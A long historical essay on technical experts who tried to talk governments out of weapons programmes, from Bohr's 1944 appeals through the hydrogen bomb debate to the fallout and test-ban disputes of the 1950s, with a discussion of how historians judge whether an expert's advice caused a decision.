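# How individual technical experts have persuaded states to abandon weapons programs

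## How a weapons programme ends, and how to tell whether an expert caused it

Scientists and engineers have long advised governments on weapons, and some have advised giving a weapon up. Such attempts became frequent after 1944, when physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, began to worry about the consequences of their work. Since then experts have argued, usually without success, against nuclear tests, biological weapons, nerve gas, missile defences and, most recently, weapons that select their targets with software. The best-known success is that of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who argued against biological weapons to officials in Washington before President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969.

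The physicist Gronlund (2023) argues in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* that scientists who challenged the Pentagon helped to bring about limits on nuclear testing and missile defence, and that a few of them were responsible for the ratification of one treaty. But there are nearly always other possible explanations, such as a lack of money, a loss of interest among the generals, opposition from voters, or the collapse of the enemy. Choosing between them requires knowing exactly what the state gave up, who made the decision, and what evidence connects that person to the expert.

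### What a state can give up

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. Besides blast and heat, they produce fallout, radioactive material that spreads through the atmosphere and later settles on the ground. Chemical weapons are poisons, such as mustard gas and nerve gas. Biological weapons are living organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, used to cause disease. Toxins are poisons that living organisms make, but they do not reproduce, so they fall between chemical and biological weapons. A government that renounces germs may therefore still have to decide about toxins.

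Any of these weapons passes through several stages, and a state can stop at one while carrying on with the others.

| Stage | What happens | Example of a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Scientists find out whether a weapon is possible | Rare; most agreements leave research alone |
| Testing | Engineers try out working devices | Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963: no nuclear tests except underground |
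| Production and stockpiling | Factories make the weapon and the armed services store it | Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 |
| Deployment | Units stand ready to fire it | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972: almost no weapons for destroying incoming missiles |
| Use | Commanders fire it in war | Geneva Protocol of 1925: no use of chemical or biological weapons in war, though states may possess them |

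Outsiders can observe some stages of a weapons programme better than others. Instruments in other countries can detect the shaking from a large underground explosion, but a laboratory experiment causes none. This affects verification, or how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, and helps explain why governments have found it easier to ban tests than research. But continued research can later undo an agreement's limits. The ABM Treaty allowed work on defensive technology, and Gronlund traces the treaty's eventual end to that permission.

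A state can stop by unilateral renunciation, which means giving up a weapon without waiting for others to do the same. This needs no inspectors, and a president can do it with a signature, though a later president can reverse it the same way. A government can also declare a moratorium, a temporary halt, here to nuclear tests, without a binding treaty. A treaty binds several states and is much slower. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT), but neither ratified the agreement until 1990 because they could not settle how to measure the explosions. A technical expert may be able to help resolve that kind of dispute. In a unilateral renunciation, the expert may have only one person to persuade.

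### Who decides in Washington and Moscow

In the United States the president decides whether to build, keep or renounce a weapon. The options usually come from the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, advise the president collectively. Congress can deny money to a programme the president wants or keep funding one the president would drop. Two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty, and senators listen closely to the Joint Chiefs' advice on it.

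An expert in Washington has many ways to reach policymakers. During the review before Nixon's 1969 decision, the National Security Council received papers from the Joint Chiefs, the Pentagon's own analysts, the State Department and the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists attached to the White House from 1957 to 1973. A president can also remove one of these channels. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) recounts how Nixon dismantled the advisory system after a handful of its scientists publicly opposed his projects.

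Experts in the Soviet Union had fewer ways to influence weapons policy, and no legislature could refuse a treaty or a budget. The general secretary of the Communist Party presided over the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Alongside it was the Defence Council, which Jones (1984) describes as the highest government body specialising in national security. Sherr counts the Defence Council, the Defence Ministry and the General Staff as the three bodies that mattered most in nuclear arms control. Another ministry, given the deliberately bland name of Medium Machine Building, made the nuclear weapons and employed their designers. A designer with doubts had to take them to his own minister or go over the minister's head.

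In 1969 the Politburo set up a commission, known to insiders as the Big Five, to supervise arms negotiations, and a working group of officials served under it. Savel'yev and Detinov, who took part in the process until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, wrote the first inside account of it. CNA (2024), an American defence research organisation, treats the two groups as a model of a working system. It also warns that the military's weight in such a system depends partly on whether officers can monopolise information and keep civilians out. A scientist with independent knowledge could break that monopoly if the leadership wanted it broken. Sagdeev says in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that in the early 1980s Soviet leaders brought the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who had developed high-powered lasers, into their reviews of missile defence proposals.

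In *Unarmed Forces*, a study based on Russian archives and interviews, Evangelista concluded that foreign scientists and activists at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. His article *The paradox of state strength* describes how these outsiders could campaign more freely after 1989, as Soviet institutions loosened, but achieved less. This is probably because few people can reach the leader of a centralised state, but the leader's agreement is enough to change policy.

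### Access, argument and timing

Attempts to talk a state out of a weapon differ in three respects that a historian can compare from case to case.

Access is how an expert's advice reaches the person who decides, whether through a friendship, a committee seat, a classified study, a letter, testimony to Congress or an article in the press. Even direct access can fail, since a president may listen politely to a scientist and then forget the advice.

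An expert's argument includes both the request and the reasons for it. Scientists have told governments that a weapon was immoral, that it would start an arms race, that it would not work, that soldiers did not need it, and that other countries would find it easier to copy than to invent. Only some of these reasons draw on technical knowledge, and an official may feel as qualified as a physicist to judge what is moral. Much also depends on whether there is a counter-expert, a scientist of comparable standing who gives the same decision-maker the opposite advice. A president who hears two eminent physicists contradict each other can pick the one he already agrees with.

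Timing means when the advice arrives relative to the decision, and what else is happening then, such as a new administration, a review already under way, a scandal or a war. It is the hardest of the three for an expert to control, although some have spent years preparing for an opportunity that lasted a few months.

### The test of influence

Political scientists face the same problem when they ask whether one event caused another in a single case. Their usual method, process tracing, is to work out what evidence each explanation should have left behind and then look for it. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of test. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to stay in contention, but passing does not prove it. Passing a "smoking gun test" comes close to proving an explanation, but failing one does not rule it out.

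For an expert's influence on a weapons decision, four questions do most of the work:

1. Was the advice new to the decision-maker?
2. Did it arrive before the decision-maker chose?
3. Do papers from the time show officials using it?
4. Would the decision probably have been the same without it?

The simplest test is whether the advice came before the decision, because advice given afterwards cannot have caused it. The advice is usually easy to date, but the decision is often not, since leaders make up their minds before they sign anything, and sometimes there is no clear moment. According to History News Network's *What Presidents Talk About When They Talk About Hiroshima*, most historians of Hiroshima find that the White House never debated whether to drop the bomb. The men involved put together the story of a careful decision afterwards.

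Novelty is a looser requirement. A president who has already heard a point from his staff may still need a famous scientist to make it, so that he can quote the scientist to the Joint Chiefs. The expert then contributes by giving the president political cover rather than by changing his mind.

Mahoney adds that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. Having urged a president to sign a treaty proves very little about an adviser's influence if fifty people did the same. But if only one adviser made a particular point, and that point appears in the paper that went to the president, coincidence is hard to believe. Similarly, a record that doesn't mention the adviser is stronger evidence against their influence if a secretary took full minutes than if two men settled the matter on a walk.

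The question of what would have happened otherwise is the hardest of the four to answer, because nobody can rerun the case. Wang (2026) explains that, in process tracing generally, a causal claim seems to need evidence about a world without the cause, but historians have evidence only about the actual one. In practice, they can take the rival explanations one by one and ask how well each would account for the outcome alone. The explanations can be compatible. For example, a scientist's memorandum may have mattered only because the army had already lost interest in the weapon. Evidence that confirms one explanation and eliminates the others is rare, according to the guidance site BetterEvaluation, so most verdicts can only be "probably" or "probably not".

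Two of Gronlund's own examples look different in light of these questions. One is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile defence using satellites and lasers. By May 1986 some 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged to refuse its funding, and in 1987 the American Physical Society published a study that, in Gronlund's summary, found the scheme unworkable. She writes that President Bill Clinton cancelled it in 1993 after this opposition had weakened it politically. But the programme continued for about six years after the height of the campaign, and in that time the Soviet Union, the enemy that had justified it, ceased to exist. The scientists may well have helped to keep the programme small, but it is much more doubtful that they ended it.

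Her other example is stronger. In April 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, published a report arguing that an attacker could use many different countermeasures to defeat the planned missile defence system, even if it worked perfectly. Five months later Clinton declined to deploy the system, and in his speech he gave its vulnerability to countermeasures as one of his reasons. The timing and the shared argument suggest that the report influenced him, but they don't prove it. An interceptor had failed in a test that July, which gave Clinton another reason to wait, and he may have had reasons he wasn't willing to give in public.

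### Why minutes weigh more than memoirs

Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied armies in western Europe, gave two accounts of a conversation that illustrate the trouble with memoirs. In a 1948 book, he described telling Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that he hoped the United States would never have to use the atomic bomb. His second memoir, published in 1963 and quoted in the Stanford University course handout *Critical Thinking* (2012), placed the meeting in July 1945 and included his belief that Japan was already trying to surrender. The historian Barton Bernstein checked the story against every corroborating source he could find and concluded that the conversation probably never took place.

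*New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings*, from History News Network, describes a diary published by the National Security Archive that records Eisenhower expressing regret over the use of the bomb at a social occasion a few months after Hiroshima. The diary is good evidence that he had misgivings by then, but not that he told Stimson about them before the bombing, when doing so could have mattered. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, is the only high official whose doubts about bombing cities are on record from before Hiroshima.

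An expert's account can be wrong even if the expert is honest. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, recalled in a 2003 interview that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had told him the bomb's whole purpose was to subdue the Russians. According to the Stanford handout, one well-informed reader thinks Rotblat misremembered, because the remark was out of character for Groves. The handout adds that people can be completely certain of a memory that is completely wrong.

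The Irish writer and former diplomat Conor Cruise O'Brien explains, in a passage reproduced in the University of Arizona's *Evaluating Memoirs*, that historians prefer evidence from the time that was never meant for the public. They turn to memoirs reluctantly, and then mainly for admissions that hurt the author. Applied to scientific advisers, this gives a rough order of trust: minutes, memoranda and private diaries from the weeks around the decision, then public speeches from the same weeks, then memoirs, and finally interviews given decades later. A statement that goes against the speaker's own interest moves up the order. The claim that an adviser persuaded the president is much stronger evidence when it comes from a general who opposed the adviser than when it comes from the adviser.

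Papers from the time can also mislead. Vannevar Bush, who directed American science during the Second World War, would win President Franklin Roosevelt's approval for an idea and then present it to colleagues as Roosevelt's own, because they could not easily argue with the president. A historian who trusted a memorandum written this way would miss the adviser's role. Fewer Soviet papers are available, and much of what is public comes from participants such as Savel'yev and Detinov or Sagdeev, so conclusions about Soviet cases need more caution.

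### Failures and partial successes

Meselson had a contact near the president and a good argument, but these have not always been enough for a scientist to get the result he wanted. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and experienced presidential adviser who opposed the Vietnam War, worked on an "electronic barrier" that he hoped would shorten it. Bridger describes Kistiakowsky's dismay as military leaders used the research to promote the outcomes he had wanted to prevent.

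Choosing cases by their outcome can distort a study's conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes repeated the tests from three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusion changed each time. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on the same bias, observes that arguments about it often depend on what counts as the outcome and which cases make a fair comparison. For weapons advice, a fair comparison includes the experts whom governments ignored. It should also include weapons that states dropped without any scientist's prompting, because those show how often programmes end anyway.

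The outcome needs to be defined with equal care, because most of the successes were partial. Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely in 1969, but for lethal chemical weapons he promised only that the United States would not use them first. The Soviet Union secretly continued its own biological programme. The 1963 treaty moved American, British and Soviet nuclear tests underground without stopping them, while France and China, which had not signed, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Clinton signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996 and the Senate refused to ratify it, though Gronlund wrote in 2023 that the United States was still abiding by it.

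## Warnings that governments rejected, 1944–1952

The experts whom governments ignored included some of the most eminent physicists of the 1940s, and most of them reached the officials making the decisions. Between 1944 and 1952 they made four unsuccessful attempts to prevent or slow a nuclear arms race.

### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had explained the structure of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943. British officials told him about the Allied bomb project when he reached London, and he soon joined the British scientists working on it at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that Robert Oppenheimer directed. Bohr expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down and Soviet physicists to build their own bomb.

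Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, and to open talks on controlling it. They would not have to hand over any designs. In a memorandum of July 1944, which Bohr (1950) quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN*, he warned that any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He added in March 1945 that an offer made later, during an arms race, would look like coercion. Telling Stalin would only give up a secret that the Allies were about to lose anyway, because the first explosion would show every physicist in the world that a bomb could work.

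Bohr reached Roosevelt and Churchill through friends. Sir John Anderson, minister responsible for the British side of the project, supported him privately. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge close to Roosevelt, took Bohr's ideas to the President and came back with an encouraging message for Churchill. But according to Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 was a disaster. Churchill was busy preparing the Normandy landings and spent the meeting discussing other matters with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell. Sir Henry Dale, president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would let him down. Six days later Bohr tried again in a letter (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944).

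Roosevelt was much friendlier when he saw Bohr on 26 August. He praised Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill. The two leaders met in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In the note they initialled there, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project. They also ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr "ought to be confined".

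Bohr had never proposed informing the world. In a 1964 lecture, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer said that Bohr had wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records a White House meeting four weeks after Bohr's interview, at which Roosevelt asked whether Bohr was trustworthy. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science chief, also misunderstood Bohr, believing that he favoured using the bomb as a threat against Germany and leaving its control to Britain and America, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

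The stated reason for the rejection was security. Frankfurter had no clearance to know about the bomb. Pyotr Kapitza, a Soviet physicist and old colleague of Bohr's, had also invited him to Moscow. Bohr had shown Kapitza's letter to the British Secret Service, which helped him write a reply declining the invitation, but the contact still counted against him. Bush wrote the next day in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

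Bohr's poor speaking probably mattered less than it seems. Anderson, an experienced minister, had also displeased Churchill by raising the subject that spring. The Hyde Park note also committed Britain and the United States to developing atomic energy together after the war, for military and commercial purposes, and bringing in Stalin would have put that partnership at risk. But the secrecy was already failing. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) explains that Stalin had started a weapons programme in 1943 using intelligence from the Allied one. Oppenheimer admired Bohr's plan but said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that it would have worked.

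### Szilard, Franck and the scientific panel

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, prepared his own warning for Roosevelt in the spring of 1945. Roosevelt died before reading it, and the White House sent Szilard to James Byrnes, whom President Harry Truman was about to make Secretary of State. They met on 28 May at Byrnes's home in South Carolina. Szilard argued that using the bomb would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. By his later account, Byrnes replied that Congress would want results for the two billion dollars it had spent, and that a display of the bomb might make the Russians more manageable in eastern Europe. Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policy had made a bad impression. Each man's account favors himself, but both describe a meeting that went badly. Szilard was still trying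 to find a receptive leader in 1947, when he published the article *To Stalin*.

Szilard's colleagues at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, tried an official route. The laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, allowed the physicist James Franck, who had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War, to lead a study of the bomb's political consequences. Franck and six others, including Szilard, finished the Franck Report on 11 June 1945. They argued that a surprise attack on a Japanese city would make an arms race inevitable, because no one would trust American proposals for controlling the bomb afterward. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations instead. They added that if the government thought international control was unlikely, it had even more reason to wait, since the race would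 begin with the first explosion.

Compton forwarded the report to Stimson, the Secretary of War, with a letter pointing out that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. It came too late to shape the main recommendation, because on 1 June Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had already recommended using it against Japan without warning. But the committee did ask its scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, whether a demonstration could work. The panel's reply on 16 June settled the matter for any official who had no wish to change course: "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war."

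Von Hippel objects that the committee's question ignored what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, which was Franck's main concern. The panel's members were counter-experts with the highest standing in physics, but physics could not settle the question, and they had little basis for judging how Japan would react. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

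The panel did support part of Bohr's idea. It recommended talking to the allies, including the Soviet Union, before using the bomb, and the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June. Byrnes opposed this. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon. On 17 July, the day after the first atomic test, Szilard and 68 colleagues signed a petition to Truman. As Gronlund recounts, they warned that the country would bear responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation". Groves held the petition until 1 August, after the order to bomb had gone out, and Truman probably never saw it.

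### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected. The test gave Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, a strong argument for the hydrogen bomb, which he had been pursuing since 1942. The Super, as the Americans then called it, would use an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, a financier who sat on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made the bombs, joined Teller in lobbying for a crash programme. They and their allies argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build the Super, that giving it up would make the United States a second-class power, and that it was morally no different from any other weapon.

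The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the United States should start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, three months before Truman decided, and heard from the State Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. All eight members present opposed it. They also recommended producing more fissionable material and developing atomic bombs for the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons as such.

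The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, and said that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once the problem of ignition was solved, only the weight that an aircraft could carry would limit the size of the explosion, because adding more deuterium was cheap. A ship or submarine could carry a larger weapon.

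The members disagreed about what to do next. Six, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the Super. They argued that it could become "a weapon of genocide" and that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, used harsher language, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to inviting other countries to make the same pledge. They thought instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. Their proposal was politically stronger because it offered the president something in return and a means of verification. Glenn Seaborg, the ninth member, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he could not bring himself to oppose the project, but the report omitted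 this.

The commissioners split three to two against a crash programme. Truman appointed a National Security Council committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and AEC chairman David Lilienthal. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer and later asked an aide how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". In January the Joint Chiefs sent a memorandum supporting the Super. Truman read it before the committee had reported and told an assistant that it made a lot of sense.

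The committee met Truman for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. One State Department official later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue. The scientists had advised the right people in time, but they had not given Truman a convincing answer to his question about the Russians. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, also stress that the debate had become public by the end of 1949, which put pressure on Truman to act. Galison and Bernstein (1989) describe a dispute over military strategy and the balance of power as well as physics. Generals and diplomats had as good a claim as the scientists to be heard on the first two subjects.

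### The proposal to postpone the test

Teller's original design didn't work. In the spring of 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. The AEC scheduled the first test, code-named Mike, for 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election.

Acheson had meanwhile appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bush as a member. That autumn the panel proposed postponing Mike and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. The proposal developed Fermi and Rabi's idea further. Neither side could rely on such a weapon without a large test, which the other would detect, so the agreement would need no inspectors. Once the Americans had tested, the Soviet Union would be unlikely to accept a ban that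 left it behind. Mike would also show Soviet designers that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and its fallout might give them clues to the design. The panel thought the next president should make such an important decision.

The panel's proposal to postpone the Mike test reached senior officials only weeks before the test, after more than two years of work on the bomb. In October, Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett said that officials should drop the idea and destroy any papers about it. Truman indicated that he would welcome a delay for technical reasons but would not order one. The engineers were ready, and Mike exploded on schedule with a force of more than ten million tons of TNT. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, later argued in The New York Review of Books that the American and Soviet governments may have missed "a great opportunity for workable arms control". He noted that neither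 had ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

### Whether the Soviet Union was building it anyway

Supporters of Truman's decision say that American restraint would only have given Stalin a lead. Soviet archives partly support them. Spies had been sending Moscow reports about the American superbomb since 1945, and in March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the Soviet government ordered physicists in June 1948 to find out whether such a weapon was feasible. That autumn Andrei Sakharov, a young theorist, thought of the "Layer Cake", a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. This all happened before Oppenheimer's committee met, so nothing it recommended could have prevented Soviet research.

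Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, made no new administrative decisions on the hydrogen bomb until Truman's announcement, and his committee took up the subject within four days of it. On 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered the construction of a Layer Cake bomb with a yield of one million tons of TNT, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. The timing suggests that Truman's announcement prompted the order, but Beria had tested his first atomic bomb in August 1949 and may have been ready for the next project anyway.

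Sakharov had no doubt that Stalin and Beria would have pressed on. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His opinion carries weight because he later campaigned against nuclear testing and had little reason to defend Truman's decision, though he wasn't present when Stalin and Beria made theirs. Oppenheimer's majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would succeed within a decade. The Soviets exploded the Layer Cake in August 1953, with a force of 400,000 tons of TNT, and a two-stage bomb similar to Teller and Ulam's in November 1955.

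This evidence is much stronger against the majority's unconditional promise than against the proposal to ban tests. American tests drove the Soviet programme forward. A month after Mike, Beria ordered his scientists to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. Goncharov writes that news of another American explosion, in March 1954, convinced them that an effective design existed, and they worked it out within weeks. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that Mike's fallout may well have revealed the secret of compression to them, but this is harder to reconcile with Goncharov's dates, which put the breakthrough sixteen months after Mike. Without American tests to learn from, the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer to build a two-stage bomb, perhaps until 1957 or 1958. The United States would still have had a large stock of atomic bombs in the meantime.

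### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

The argument over who had helped the Soviet Union became an argument about Oppenheimer. Wellerstein and Geist write that Teller blamed him and others for squandering an American lead, while the physicist Hans Bethe thought Oppenheimer had been right not to support Teller's early designs. In 1954 a popular book by the journalists James Shepley and Clay Blair brought the dispute to the public. According to a rebuttal written that year and later printed in Los Alamos Science, the book's sources were people with extreme views.

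Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. At the hearing the following spring, the accusations included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and his attempt, with Bush, to delay the first test. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC upheld that decision by four votes to one in June 1954, citing his character and past association with communists rather than his advice on the bomb. The Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, cancelled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

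Oppenheimer never advised the government on weapons again. Rabi, who had signed the harsher statement against the hydrogen bomb, kept his clearance. In 1957 he urged President Eisenhower to stop nuclear testing, the same year Teller promised Eisenhower a "clean" bomb with little fallout.

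## Fallout, rival scientists and the pause in nuclear testing, 1954–1958

Eisenhower was willing to hear both Rabi and Teller in 1957 because nuclear tests had become a problem for American diplomacy. The problem began on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Bravo. The bomb released 15 megatons (the force of 15 million tons of TNT), more than twice what its designers expected. Fallout drifted onto inhabited islands and onto a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose 23 crewmen fell ill. One of them died that September. By then the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to tests.

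### The dispute over fallout

Strauss, the AEC chairman, told reporters that the fishermen's burns probably came from chemicals in the coral dust rather than from radioactivity. The commission did not disclose until February 1955 that Bravo had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles.

Rotblat, by then a professor in London, worked out why the fallout was so heavy. Japanese scientists had analysed ash from the boat and found a great deal of waste from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A bomb that got most of its energy from fusion should have been fairly clean, because fusion leaves little long-lived radioactive waste. Rotblat concluded that the bomb had a third stage, in which neutrons from the fusion fuel split atoms in an outer jacket of ordinary uranium. He estimated that this increased the radioactivity about a thousandfold. Officials had said that fallout did not grow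 in proportion to the size of the bomb.

Scientists found it harder to estimate how many people the tests would harm. In 1957 a committee of British scientists that included Rotblat estimated that a bomb like Bravo might eventually give bone cancer to 1,000 people for every megaton exploded. The American chemist Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1954, said that about 10,000 people had died or were dying of leukaemia because of the tests. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, replied that fallout gave people a much smaller dose than natural radiation did, and that the risk was tiny compared with others they accepted.

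Part of this disagreement was scientific, because nobody knew whether very small doses caused proportionately few cancers or none. The rest was about how to describe the same risk. Libby described the risk to each individual, and Pauling described the total number of deaths. A one-in-300,000 chance of dying is negligible to any one person, but across the three billion people then alive it means 10,000 deaths.

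The administration also had scientists to cite. In October 1956, while Eisenhower's election opponent was calling for an end to hydrogen bomb tests, the White House released a defence of testing. In *Memorandum for the President*, Strauss (1956) divided the question into disarmament and fear of fallout, and attached a document endorsed by a group of American scientists.

### What Pauling's petition achieved

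In May 1957 Pauling began collecting scientists' signatures on a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. It warned that every test added to the radiation harming people everywhere and would increase the number of children born with serious defects. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 he presented the United Nations with more than 9,000 signatures from dozens of countries.

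Eisenhower told reporters in June 1957 that scientists seemed to be straying outside their own fields and that the campaign looked almost organised. That month the Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, asked for a narrower ban that covered only tests of large weapons. According to its newsletter (FAS 1957), its executive committee thought this would need no complicated inspection, because instruments outside a country could detect any explosion above 100 kilotons.

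Pauling's figures seem to have persuaded nobody who advised the president. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) includes the minutes of a meeting on 26 April 1958 between Dulles, the Secretary of State, and a group of disarmament advisers. One of them, General Alfred Gruenther, suggested finding an authoritative study to establish that fallout from tests was harmless. Strauss and the president's science adviser, James Killian, disagreed about testing, but both told him that the American and British scientific academies and research councils had already supplied one. Ambassador James Wadsworth expected a forthcoming United Nations report to be reassuring too, but feared that a sentence or two about genetic damage would get all the headlines. The minutes record no mention of Pauling. He probably added to the public alarm that worried these officials, but they treated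 the alarm as a political problem and did not accept his reasons for it.

### Teller's clean bomb

Teller wanted to deal with fallout by testing more. On 24 June 1957 he, Lawrence and Mark Mills, a physicist at the AEC's weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, went with Strauss to see Eisenhower. According to FAS, the three scientists told the president that they could already build a hydrogen bomb with 95 per cent less fallout, and that further work should remove nearly all the rest. Such a bomb would not need the uranium jacket that Rotblat had identified. If they were right, a test ban would mean that the victims of any future war faced dirty bombs that a few more years of work could have replaced.

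The visit came while American diplomats in London were proposing a temporary halt to tests. Eisenhower seems to have heard no expert with an opposing view that day. According to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the historian Gregg Herken's source notes for *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Eisenhower suggested at the end of the meeting that the United States might share the clean bomb with "the other fellow". Outside the room, Teller asked General Andrew Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary, to tell Eisenhower that this was a bad idea. Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. Dulles was sceptical and wrote urging him not to abandon the idea of a test ban.

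The visitors' promise left out technical objections. Herbert York, the director of Livermore, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as an ordinary hydrogen bomb, which made it a poor warhead for a missile. Neutrons from the explosion would also make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive, however little fission the bomb itself used. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had called it stupid to talk of clean weapons when the job they did was dirty, as Eisenhower's staff reminded the president in *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957).

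### Rabi's visit after Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. On 29 October Rabi went to the White House as chairman of a science committee attached to the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency that prepared the economy for war. Strauss and two national security officials, Robert Cutler and Gordon Gray, also attended. Goodpaster wrote up the discussion the next day, and the State Department later published his record, *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), in its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

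Rabi came mainly to propose an emergency defence against Soviet missiles. His committee believed that the warhead the Russians were building had a defect that early American ones had shared. A 100-kiloton explosion within several miles of it, more than 100,000 feet up, would set the warhead off too soon and with little force. This defence would fail once Soviet designers corrected the defect, which they seemed certain to do if they kept testing. Stopping tests at once would therefore preserve the defect. Rabi also thought it a tragedy that the United States had not stopped tests before the most recent Soviet series.

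Eisenhower agreed with the general idea but disliked the timing. He recalled having often said that if the United States was ahead, it should agree to stop "to freeze our advantage". But stopping now would be a sudden and complete reversal that he would have to explain to the public and the allies. Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, had suggested an early halt, and the administration had turned him down. Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions and warned that the Russians could steal American secrets even if both sides stopped testing.

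Rabi then said that Eisenhower had made a great mistake in accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence. The president answered that he had seen them at the request of Congress's atomic energy committee and they were eminent in their field. When he asked whether the rival groups respected each other, Rabi replied only that they had known one another for twenty years or more. Eisenhower wanted the scientists to meet, settle their differences and consider whether a country could hide a test. Rabi then drew back, saying that his group was not recommending an end to tests, "but simply that this action be studied".

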